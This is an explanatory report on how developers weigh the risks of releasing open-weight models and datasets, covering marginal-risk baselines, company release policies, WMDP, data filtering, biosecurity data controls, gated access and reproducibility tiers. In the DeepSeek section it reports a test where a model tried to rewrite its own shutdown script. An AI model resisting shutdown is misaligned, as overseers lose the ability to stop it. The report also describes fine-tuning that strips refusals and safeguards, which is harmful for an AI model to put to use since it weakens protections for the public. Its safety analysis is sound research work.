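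OpenAI published the ordinary gpt-oss weights and kept the specially trained versions private. Its paper describes the training only in general terms, and the team argued that the value of being open about the study outweighed what attackers could learn from it. Lei and colleagues were less restrictive and printed their settings.

### What a worst-case test can miss

Some of the study's flaws make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. The researchers didn't have the capacity to give the rival models the same harmful training, so they compared the harmfully trained gpt-oss with unmodified rivals. The gap in measured danger would probably have been smaller if they had trained all the models this way.

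Other flaws make the measured risk too low. The training sets were small, and the cybersecurity exercises included plenty of cryptography but no real-world vulnerabilities that the software's makers didn't know about. The model used basic tools, and a more elaborate arrangement of cooperating programs might have done better. The researchers also did not try to restore the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. "Worst case" therefore means the worst that this team produced with these methods, and attackers who download the same weights years later can use better methods.

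Even an accurate score does not measure risk. Two models with equal scores may differ in how much they cost to run, how easily people can retrain them and how often they invent facts. Wallace and colleagues left out these differences, and they did not measure how many people would attempt an attack, which the formula for marginal risk requires. Some of their confidence intervals were several points wide, so they could not always tell which of two models was better.

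Few university groups could afford to repeat the study, but comparing an edited model with its base model is simpler. The two have the same size and running costs, so a difference in their scores is better evidence about the edit than a difference between gpt-oss and Kimi K2 is about either company's release. A team can give both models the same tests, and include the strongest public model to check whether the new ability is already available. These tests would still miss skills that appear only after further training.

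### The rising baseline

The main objection to measuring marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues raise this objection to their own approach. They warn that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach a dangerous level of risk without a clear jump in risk at any one release, and they want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

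Suppose that twenty releases each add 2% to the risk that existed just before. The total is then

1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49

times the original risk, an increase of about 49%. Adding up twenty increases of 2% would give only 40%, but each increase also applies to the ones before it. After 35 such releases the risk has doubled. Every one of the 35 teams could truthfully report that it had added 2%.

Some studies would probably report no added risk from a release that had slightly increased it, because a test with a margin of error of several points can't reliably distinguish a very small increase from none. A long run of honest studies could therefore find no measurable change while the total risk kept growing. This problem is especially likely with edited models because they are cheap to make and people upload them in large numbers.

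One reply is that risk compounds across releases only if each model is more useful to attackers than the last or reaches people the earlier ones did not. An attacker usually needs only the most useful model available, so if the first of twenty releases raises the risk by 2% and the other nineteen are no better, the total stays close to 2%. Compounding is therefore more likely across a series of steadily stronger models than across a thousand copies of a model without safeguards.

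Defences can also improve. In the example, if defenders cut the risk by 2% after each release, the risk ends slightly below its starting level. Kapoor and colleagues include future defences in their fifth step for this reason, and Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model too risky to publish today may become safer to publish as defences improve. But defenders may not keep pace, and a team that relies on better defences should say which ones.

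A team can also reply that holding back its own work would not lower the baseline. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to give up this reasoning.

### Fixed baselines, absolute limits and budgets

There are three main alternatives to a baseline that moves with each release. The table applies them to the same example of twenty increases of 2%.

| Yardstick | What the team compares its release with | Result for the twentieth release | Main difficulty |
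|---|---|---|---|
| Moving baseline | The world just before the release | Risk is 2% higher | Overlooks all earlier increases |
| Fixed baseline | The world at a chosen date, or without open models | Risk is 49% higher | Holds a late release responsible for increases that others caused |
| Absolute limit | A level of danger that no release may reach | Depends on how close to the limit the risk was at the start | Allows any increase below the limit |
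| Cumulative budget | A total increase that several releases share | Not allowed if the budget is 20%, which the tenth release would exceed | Somebody has to keep the account |

Kapoor and colleagues word their second and third steps in terms of the risks and defences that would exist without open models, which is close to a fixed baseline. That baseline rises as closed models improve, but not when another team uploads a model. They don't present it as an answer to the objection, and they also accept comparisons with the present state of the world. OpenAI's open-weight baseline was the set of models people could obtain in mid-2025, so it would change as more models were released.

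A fixed baseline becomes less informative about individual release decisions as equivalent models accumulate. It is more useful for judging the whole field, as a regulator or model-sharing site might.

Wallace and colleagues argue for considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk, and their study used the "High" level as an absolute limit. An absolute limit stays the same when somebody else releases a dangerous model. However, it helps little in judging small edits, because almost none of them would reach a limit meant for catastrophes. Somebody also has to set the limit and find a test that measures how close a model is to it.

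A budget would deal most directly with gradual accumulation, because each small increase would use up part of it. A budget for the whole field would need an organisation with the authority to count everyone's releases, and none of the sources discussed here proposes one. A single company could more easily track its own releases, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek appears to be taking a step in that direction. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the technology outlet Zhidongxi, reports that the company's new policy requires its assessors to record the severity, likelihood, uncertainty, marginal contribution and cumulative contribution of each risk. The article mentions no limit on the cumulative contribution, so the policy as described creates a record rather than a budget.

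### How Thinking Machines and DeepSeek word their conditions

Two companies that publish open-weight models explained their reasoning in the second half of 2026, and both start by comparing a release with existing models.

Thinking Machines Lab explained in July how it had decided to release two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models available, so the company mainly considered whether their weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. It added that showing a model does not advance dangerous capabilities is not enough, because the model could still make an existing capability easier to use. The company therefore also considered whether people could customise Inkling easily, how accessible it was, and whether its ability to handle images and sound made a difference. Wallace and colleagues had left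 out these factors, among others.

Thinking Machines ran its own tests for harmful knowledge and behaviour, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to find the worst they could do. The outside testers looked for help with weapons and cyberattacks, harm to vulnerable users, and signs of scheming or sabotage, among other things. The company concluded that Inkling was not likely to add material risk. It did not define "material", so readers can't tell how large an increase would have stopped the release.

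DeepSeek's policy, a 12-page summary dated 3 December, has more formal rules. The company sorts each new model into one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the conditions for publishing the weights:

| Tier | Ability compared with existing models | Condition for releasing the weights |
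|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Level with or above it, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce risk, a test without external safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red lines; committee approval |

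DeepSeek assigns separate tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model with a mediocre average can still lead in one of these areas. An overall ranking would therefore be a poor guide to the risk of edited models, whose makers often improve only one skill.

The company also requires a separate approval for publishing weights, even for a model it has already cleared for its hosted service. It tests the model without the filters that run on its own servers, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. When Concordia AI, a safety organisation, evaluated a DeepSeek model with and without the provider's safeguards in November, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with them and 40% without them. Testing without filters does not go as far as OpenAI's test, which involves training a model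 to do harm.

The tier boundaries move as other models improve. Once any company publishes a stronger open-weight model, a model that would have been L2 becomes L1 and no longer needs the red-line analysis. The boundary of L3 rises whenever closed models improve. The red lines, which DeepSeek based on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, are closer to an absolute limit, but they apply only in the two upper tiers. If the strongest open-weight model were already past a red line, a slightly weaker one could still qualify as L1. As a general safeguard against this, DeepSeek says in the policy that it will not go ahead with any release whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable.

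| | Thinking Machines | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Existing open-weight models | The strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones |
| If the model is no more capable than the baseline | Also considers whether it makes harm easier | Standard procedures suffice if it is weaker than the strongest open-weight model |
| Test of the weights | Fine-tuning for worst-case ability | Evaluation without external safeguards |
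| Limit independent of other models | None stated for Inkling | Red lines for L2 and L3 |
| Effect of better defences | May justify a later release | Counts among the benefits of open weights |

Neither company gives a number for the risk it would accept. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. DeepSeek does promise a statement with each model that summarises the evaluation and the reasons for release.

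The status of DeepSeek's policy is also uncertain. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), reports that the policy had disappeared from the company's website by 4 December, a day after it appeared. Guancha worked from a copy that others had saved and gave no reason for the removal.

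## When do datasets need different rules from weights?

OpenAI and DeepSeek assess a release by testing the model. Nobody can test a dataset in the same way, because its effect depends on which model someone trains on it, and that model may not exist yet. A team with an edited model and the examples that produced it therefore has to decide separately whether to publish each, and may have good reason to publish only one.

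### How data differ from weights

Anyone can read a typical training dataset as text, but nobody can search a file of weights for a sentence. This makes a dataset easier to check, since a team can go through the examples and delete the worrying ones before publishing. It also makes the data useful to people who never train a model, because they can learn directly from any detailed instructions it contains.

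Datasets also stay useful for longer than adapters, because people can train other models on them, as several groups did with the emergent misalignment data. A team may find that its examples do little for a model with 7 billion weights and still not know what they would do for a much stronger one in two years. They might also add less to the stronger model, if its training has already covered what they contain.

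People can also combine a dataset with others. If one laboratory publishes genetic sequences and another publishes measurements, a third party can match the two. Neither laboratory can assess the result in advance, because neither knows what the other will publish.

### Risk from compiling public material

A collection can add risk even if every item in it is already public. Suppose 10,000 papers touch on a subject and 50 of them contain what a malicious person needs. At 15 minutes a paper, checking them all takes 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. A list of the 50 titles would save nearly all of that time. It would save less time, and so add less risk, if a better search tool, such as a language model, could produce the same list in an afternoon.

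Labels can add risk in the same way. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five levels of sensitivity. Plain genetic sequences from a human virus would be at level 1, but adding labels that describe what the sequences do can move the data to level 3 or 4. Those labels may come from laboratory experiments, and a model trained on them gets the results without the experiments.

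Most research datasets carry no such danger, and withholding them can make a paper impossible to check. For example, a team's edited model might go from 60% to 75% on 200 questions that the team wrote itself, a gain of 30 questions. If 30 of the test questions had also slipped into the training examples, memorisation alone could explain the gain, and no outsider could discover this without both the test questions and the training data. Publishing the weights would not help much, because a memorised answer can look the same as one the model worked out.

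### WMDP: a public test of hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) shows how a team can divide a dataset and treat its parts differently. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure what language models know about biological, chemical and computer attacks, and to help researchers make models forget that knowledge (unlearning). AI companies already had such tests but kept them private, so outside researchers couldn't use them.

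Li, Pan and colleagues wanted to test models for dangerous knowledge, but acknowledged that compiling sensitive information for the test would help attackers. They asked instead about neighbouring subjects, earlier steps and separate components, expecting a model that knew little about these to know little about the dangerous material. Academics and consultants wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions (1,520 on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry), at a cost of more than $200,000.

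The team then filtered the questions, immediately dropping any that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped assess the whole set against US export rules. The team removed 122 biology questions.

The team kept these 122 questions private and used them to test the public set. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public biology ones, both before and after unlearning. The team could therefore argue that the public questions were a reasonable stand-in for the more dangerous ones without publishing the latter. Readers have to take this result on trust, but the rest of the paper doesn't depend on it.

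| Part of WMDP | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Published after filtering |
| 122 sensitive biology questions | Kept private |
| Code and models | Published |
| Computer security texts for models to forget | Published |
| Biology papers for models to forget | Available on application |
| General biology papers for models to retain | Published |

The biology papers are the clearest case of risk from selection. They came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, and were the papers behind the test questions. Yet SecureBio, which had helped to write WMDP, put the collection behind an application form. Applicants give their names, affiliations and collaborators, and agree not to pass the collection on to anyone else without permission. The form tells them to write in if nothing has arrived within 24 hours, which suggests that it serves more to keep a record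 of recipients than to investigate them. CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark* page on Hugging Face now lists the collection as well. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, which led the project.)

Publishing the questions let outsiders find faults in them. According to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, an outside researcher found a fault in how the team had shuffled the answers to the computer security questions. People at Google DeepMind and OpenAI pointed out biology questions with too little potential for misuse to belong in the test, and the team removed them. It also cut some computer security questions for length. *The WMDP Benchmark* as published at ICML has 3,668 questions, and at least some of those cut were not removed for being too dangerous.

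Researchers could also use the public test to compare unlearning methods. The team's method cut one 7-billion-weight model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The method was less precise with neighbouring subjects, and the model also lost much of its ordinary knowledge of virology. Li, Pan and colleagues designed the method for models that a company hosts, and acknowledged that it doesn't stop people who have the weights from teaching a model the material again.

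### Deep Ignorance: leaving material out of the training data

If a model can relearn what it has forgotten, a developer might do better to leave the material out of the training data. Deep Ignorance (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from unfiltered text, and others from text that had passed through a weaker or a stronger filter for material related to biological threats. The models were otherwise alike, so differences between them showed the effect of removing the text. The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions and other abilities with four general tests.

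Filtering lowered the scores on dangerous knowledge and left general ability largely intact. It also held up better than safeguards added after training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, report that restoring the lost performance took up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 305 million tokens, or fragments of text. Undoing safeguards added after training takes orders of magnitude less computation. Filtering is a large improvement, but further training can still recover the ability. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

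The team released its code and models, which fits the design because other researchers need the models to check how well the filtering works. A team that filters its data also ends up with a file of everything it removed. That file gathers the most sensitive documents in one place, so the reasons for withholding it are much stronger than for the filtered text or the model.

Filtering also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report* update by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) points out that developers can hardly be sure of catching every harmful document in a collection as large as those used to train leading models. It also cites evidence that filtering works better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. In biology, it can be difficult to remove only the harmful data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life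 Sciences* (2025) describes the main option as excluding large amounts of data, while the most competitive models learn from everything available.

### Evo 2: a genome model without some viruses

Evo 2 is a language model trained on genomes instead of text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) to make the model less useful for designing dangerous viruses. They then released it openly, with the code and technical information that others need to build on it, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*.

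The omission had the intended effect on the model as released. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues cite results showing that Evo 2 did poorly on predictions about viruses that infect humans. But later research found that further training could restore some of the missing ability. Maiwald and colleagues add that nobody knows how good Evo 2 would have been without the filter, since its developers never trained an unfiltered version.

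Maiwald and colleagues trained smaller protein models with and without viral data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They measured how well each model ranked the effects of mutations, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with laboratory results. From the smallest size to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23. Removing the viral data therefore mattered more as the models grew, and it hardly reduced the rest of their ability. Filtering did not give lasting protection against people who had suitable data and could train the models further.

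*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. Given these results, that justification is incomplete unless developers also consider who can get the missing data. Many people can get the data left out of Evo 2, because scientists have shared viral genomes openly for years.

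The risk of a dataset can also rise after its release, even if nobody changes it. One more public copy of some viral data adds little risk while most developers train on everything they can find. But if developers start leaving such data out, that copy gives a malicious user what the models are missing. A team that publishes a dataset today can't know whether developers will do this.

### The proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels

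Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues conclude that society should control some data before developers can train on it, instead of leaving each developer to decide what to omit. Their five Biosecurity Data Levels classify data by what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
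| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave, such as which species they infect | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or escape immunity | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known forms | Screening in advance |

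At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system that holds the data. They would run their programs inside it, and staff would check the results before anything leaves. Health researchers in England and the United States already study patient records this way, although they don't train large AI models on them. The system should also stop users from removing the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous material. The data restrictions would then also keep those weights from being released, regardless of what the model's developers preferred.

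The controls would apply only to new data because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains, nobody can recall data once it is public. They would therefore do little about the viral genomes missing from Evo 2's training data. They could matter more for data from future experiments, which are expensive and need expertise that is harder to get than computing power.

Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that data controls could make publishing open weights easier to defend. If the data needed to give a model a dangerous ability are hard to get, developers have less reason to fear what will happen to a model after they publish it.

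The proposal asks the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules specific enough to leave little room for local judgement. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting them, and a committee at their institution or in their region would review each classification by a fixed deadline. The board itself would examine the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as recipients of government grants.

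Much of this responds to earlier rules. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. The authors also distrust self-regulation, because the people who fund or carry out research may be too close to it to judge its risks.

Press reports have somewhat overstated support for the scheme. Axios writes that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues write that the group endorsed only the general idea of data controls, after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. A researcher could favour controls and still object to the scheme's five levels.

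The authors call their examples preliminary. They assume that a model needs data on what viruses do, as well as their sequences, to acquire the most worrying abilities. But some models already predict how well a virus will reproduce from sequences alone, and if that approach keeps improving, the levels would need revision. A related article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), therefore recommends reassessing the restrictions regularly.

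### Objections from open science

Critics mostly worry about how controls would affect useful work, and few dispute that some data are dangerous. In the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher praises the proposal and then imagines it in force in January 2020. Researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells, and vaccine makers were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work might have fallen under level 3 or 4.

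The proposal would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak. But someone has to recognise the outbreak first, and in January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread. A panel would have had to decide without that evidence, and the decision might have been needed before the panel had met. An exception that applied automatically to any new human infection would avoid the delay, but it would open the data before anyone knew how dangerous the data were. The blog post recommends a fast mechanism but doesn't describe how it would work.

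A gatekeeper can also misuse its position. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* reports that GISAID, a widely used database of viral sequences, cut off leading research initiatives without justification. The proposal includes independent appeals to prevent this, but they would cover only bodies under the board's authority, and GISAID is a private organisation that serves the whole world. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that other countries with major laboratories would have to adopt similar rules, because open data cross borders.

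*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an earlier post on the same blog, observes that academic careers reward open release and give little credit for managing access. A small laboratory would also have to pay for secure computing. The proposal asks Congress to fund a shared platform, with user fees covering part of the running costs, but it does less to address the career incentives.

Some scientists doubt that the danger justifies controls on data. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) summarises the view of many researchers that biological AI tools help defenders more than attackers, because they speed up work on diagnostics, antitoxins and treatments. These researchers think an attacker's largest obstacle is turning a digital design into a working protein. Their view weakens the case for controlling data about harmless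 proteins more than the case for controlling level 4 data, where a mistake could be catastrophic even if an attacker is unlikely to succeed.

The objections matter less if the restrictions stay narrow, because the drawbacks that critics describe would grow with the amount of data covered. The restrictions would apply to an estimated 1% of biological data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution with Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also favours graded access but considers it an open question whether controls limited to human pathogens would be enough.

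### What NeurIPS asks about datasets

Outside biology, nobody has yet proposed comparable levels for the datasets that most AI researchers publish. In 2026 NeurIPS took the much milder step of requiring better descriptions. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced that every dataset submitted to that track must come with "Responsible AI" metadata. They hope that telling users how a dataset came about and what it is for will reduce misuse, biased results and misleading conclusions.

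Authors put the information in a Croissant file, a standard description of a dataset that software can read. NeurIPS requires eight fields:

- limitations of the data, including uses the authors advise against
- known or suspected biases
- personal or sensitive information
- the uses for which the authors have shown the data to be valid
- social impact
- whether the data include synthetic material
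- the datasets from which this one derives
- how people or programs collected, cleaned and labelled the data.

The social impact field covers risks of misuse along with fairness, benefits and any protective measures, so an author could fill it in with a sentence about fairness and never consider an attacker. The source datasets field helps reviewers who worry about compilation, because it shows which public collections a team has combined.

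Leaving the fields out can be grounds for rejection. The file also stays with the dataset as its long-term record, so later users can see the warnings without finding the paper. But reviewers check that the information is there, and NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online tool for authors, checks which fields are present. NeurIPS sets no level of risk above which a dataset needs protection.

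NeurIPS requires an accepted dataset to be public by the deadline for final papers, and may remove the paper if it isn't. It compares its recommended hosting sites partly by whether they offer gated access, but doesn't explain how gated access fits with this requirement. A team like the WMDP researchers could submit the filtered dataset without the 122 sensitive questions. This would be harder if the sensitive material were the main contribution.

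The requirement covers only submissions to this track in which a dataset is a key part of the contribution. Authors who contribute a codebase or an interactive environment don't have to host a dataset, and metadata about model weights isn't required. Most papers on edited models are submitted elsewhere, so only the general checklist applies to their datasets, such as Kane and colleagues' examples for making faulty models.

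## What lies between full release and none, and who is responsible afterwards?

Researchers who think an edited model is too risky to release openly can still share part of their work, or limit who can use the model and how. They can ask people to apply for access, as SecureBio did with the biology papers behind WMDP. They can also release the model in stages, run it on their own server, publish only the code, or attach a licence that forbids certain uses. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank CFG, favours such intermediate steps and argues that developers should open a model only as far as they have shown is safe.

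| Option | Who checks the users | What it costs honest users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated download | The team, or an automatic form | Waiting, giving their identity, sometimes a refusal | One recipient passes the file on |
| Release in stages | Nobody, though the team can watch for misuse between stages | Delay | The team sees little of the misuse, or never decided what would make it stop |
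| Hosted service | Whoever runs the server | They can't inspect the weights, and the service may end | Users get round the safeguards, or the weights leak |
| Code without weights | Nobody | Computing time and skill | Any competent programmer rebuilds the model |
| Restrictive licence | Nobody in advance; the owner can sue later | Some harmless uses are forbidden | People who mean harm ignore it |

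### Gated downloads and the LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. This single leak defeated the restriction, even though Meta's vetting may have worked for almost every applicant.

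About a month after the leak, LMSYS posted Vicuna as a set of differences from LLaMA's weights, to comply with LLaMA's licence. The leak also weakened this protection, because many people whom Meta had never approved already had the original weights.

A gate becomes less reliable as more people pass through it. If each of n recipients has the same independent chance p of letting the file out, then

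chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking the files, an invented figure, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 10 recipients, 26% with 30 and 63% with 100. Real recipients differ in how careful they are, but the risk still grows with their number. Restricting access therefore works best when few people are admitted, which also means that few people benefit from the research. Leaks are harder to prevent when the files are small. For example, a recipient could read an adapter of 13 numbers aloud over the telephone.

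Hugging Face lets uploaders require users to log in, share their username and email address, and accept the uploader's conditions before getting access to a model. The uploader can approve each person by hand or have the site approve everyone automatically. Automatic approval produces a list of users, which may help if something goes wrong later, but it keeps nobody out. Approval by hand takes time, as the Grover team found, and tends to favour applicants with a university address over students, hobbyists and researchers at unknown institutions.

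The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists such "know your customer" checks as a protection. It also describes ways to mark a model's weights so that investigators can trace copies. A team could mark each approved recipient's copy differently to find out who leaked one. The institute warns that people can defeat these marks with some effort, but compares them to fingerprints, which help criminal investigations even though careful criminals wear gloves.

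### Release in stages

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size. A team with a single edited model can instead release its components in stages, for example the code first and the adapter some months later. It can also widen access gradually, starting with a few colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute recommends monitoring a system's uses and effects at each stage before moving to the next.

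That advice is hard for a small team to follow. OpenAI had staff to watch for misuse, but a university group without them may learn only that nobody has complained between stages. If the group has published its settings, strangers may rebuild the model during the delay. Staging still takes little effort, and it gives colleagues time to find mistakes before the weights are public and can't be recalled. It works better if the team decides beforehand which findings would stop the release.

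One team's caution also does not restrict other teams. CFG notes that a company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release openly.

If a problem appears after the last stage, the team can stop downloads to slow the model's spread. The UK AI Security Institute adds that a developer can also publish a safer replacement, so that fewer people want the old version.

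### Hosted access

A team that runs the edited model on its own server keeps control over how it is used, but has to pay for the server, possibly for years after the research grant ends. Adapters reduce this cost because many of them can share one copy of the base model.

When a team offers a model only through a website, honest researchers cannot examine its internals. Haseeb and Tahir, for example, could not have identified the attention heads behind emergent misalignment just by sending the model questions. Users also depend on the team to keep the same version running, because an unannounced update can make an earlier result impossible to repeat.

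Hosting protects a model only if using the server is the easiest way to get what the model offers. Users may evade the server's filters or collect enough answers to train an imitation. If the model is an edited version of an open-weight model, an attacker can also repeat the edit without using the server. Hosted access therefore works much better for edits that depend on private data or a long, expensive training run than for an edit that cost $16.

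### Code without weights

Publishing only the code limits access by skill and equipment rather than intention. It shuts out a student without a graphics processor but gives a capable attacker nearly everything. Chen and colleagues made this choice, which is common because it satisfies most of what conferences ask about reproducibility.

The screening is weakest when an edit needs no training. Sun and colleagues calculate their weight changes with a formula, so a reader with their code and a public base model can quickly make an edited model. They describe weight editing as "inherently dual-use" and suggest that access controls may be appropriate for edits that materially change safety-critical behaviour, but they put their code on an open website. This is consistent if the controls are meant only for finished models, but restricting access to a finished model achieves little when the public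 code can produce an equivalent.

### SafeTune and its licence

Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose, such as answering medical questions, can make it refuse harmful requests less often, even if the training examples are harmless. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, a collection of programs for measuring and repairing this damage. The team, from the company Lexsi Labs, fine-tuned four small models on up to five subjects each. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the fine-tuned model refused less often than the original. The largest fall was from 78.1% to 13.6%, averaged over seven tests.

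The repairs can be quick. Fine-tuning a medical assistant on 8,000 consultations cut its refusal rate on one test from 87.0% to 57.5%. A repair that took about four seconds raised it to 72.0%, and the assistant's score on medical examination questions did not fall.

Seth and colleagues published the programs first and are releasing the damaged models, along with safer reference models, in stages. They argue that researchers can compare repair methods only by applying them to the same damaged models. They withhold harmful prompts and training data, and report refusal rates with only a few mild or censored excerpts from the models' answers. They point out that nobody deliberately trained the damaged models on harmful material, so a lower refusal rate does not show that a model has learned anything dangerous. This argument is reasonable, though fewer refusals can themselves be a risk. The team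 could have added that many models without safeguards are already public.

The ethics statement relies on a licence that Lexsi Labs wrote itself, rather than naming a finding that would halt the later stages. The licence allows free use for research, evaluation, education and audit, but forbids commercial exploitation and uses that degrade the safety behaviour of deployed models. The team calls this restriction "the mechanism bounding the dual-use risk".

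Whether the licence can do that depends on whom it binds. It binds a company that downloads SafeTune from Lexsi Labs, has a reputation to protect and can be sued. It has little effect on an anonymous user, because Lexsi Labs would have to discover the misuse and then find the person. Someone who gets a damaged model from a third party may never have agreed to the terms. Copyright might still apply to that person, but courts have not settled whether it protects model weights. The licence also doesn't cover people who write their own programs from the published descriptions, because copyright protects code and not the method behind it. Many of SafeTune's methods come from other teams' papers anyway.

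The restrictions may also affect SafeTune's intended users, whom Seth and colleagues describe as developers who fine-tuned a model and want to repair it. If such a developer works for a bank and the model is part of a product, the bank may need the commercial licence, which Lexsi Labs offers separately. The ban on commercial use would protect the company's income even if SafeTune posed no danger.

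The licence gives Lexsi Labs grounds to ask a website to remove a copy, and it may stop an established company from selling a service that weakens safeguards. But it limits people who were already fairly unlikely to cause harm, so it works better alongside other protections than in place of them.

### Checking a result when the weights are withheld

All these options except a licence leave some outsiders without the model, so they have to decide how far to believe what the authors report about it. They can rebuild many edited models from the paper, but if a rebuilt model does worse, they can't easily tell whether the original result was wrong or the paper left out a detail. The authors can help by publishing the model's answers to each test question, or by letting other researchers send new questions to a hosted copy.

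In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and two colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed a more formal approach for the most powerful models. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, they argue that the claims with the greatest consequences often have the least evidence that anyone can check. A company may announce that its model is safe to release but keep the test questions, scoring rules and danger threshold private. The researchers want NeurIPS to accept such secrecy when it is justified, but to limit what authors can conclude from evidence that others can't examine.

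| Tier | When it applies | What the authors disclose | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Test questions, code, scoring rules, data or substitutes, and the exact model version | An ordinary scientific claim |
| Controlled | Publication would add material risk, but outsiders can review the material in confidence | Everything needed, to a confidential panel or approved auditors; a summary to the public | A strong claim with stated limits |
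| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only; not a claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

Authors would list each safety claim in the paper and choose a tier for it, and reviewers could challenge the choice. Authors would also state which version of the model they tested, in what setting and with which surrounding software, and what remains uncertain.

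An invented example in the paper shows one study using all three tiers. Its authors train a model, "Frontier-7B", to refuse dangerous requests. They report that refusals on a public test rose by 23 percentage points, which anyone can check. They also claim that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private questions, which a panel examines in confidence. The panel accepts the claim with caveats, including that the automatic judge disagreed with human judges about 8% of the time. The authors mention 90 days of use without a rise in incidents only as context, because nobody outside can examine those records.

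Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest adding five checklist questions in the first year. In the second, a panel of five to seven people would review at most five papers, spending 40 to 60 hours on each. National AI safety institutes or similar bodies would hold the secret material. From the third year, accepted papers would carry labels showing how far others could check them, and authors who claimed secrecy in bad faith could face rejection.

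### What carries over to edited models

The proposal applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and to any paper that reports tests of certain dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or autonomous hacking. Most edited models are far too small to meet the first condition, but a paper on making a small model forget hazardous biology might meet the second.

A team that withholds its edited weights can report a test score as its own measurement. It has much less basis for asking readers to accept that the edit left the model's safety unchanged, unless someone independent has tested that. Vishwarupe and colleagues draw a similar distinction between describing a result and using it to justify a decision. Claiming in a release statement that there is no risk is using a result to justify a decision.

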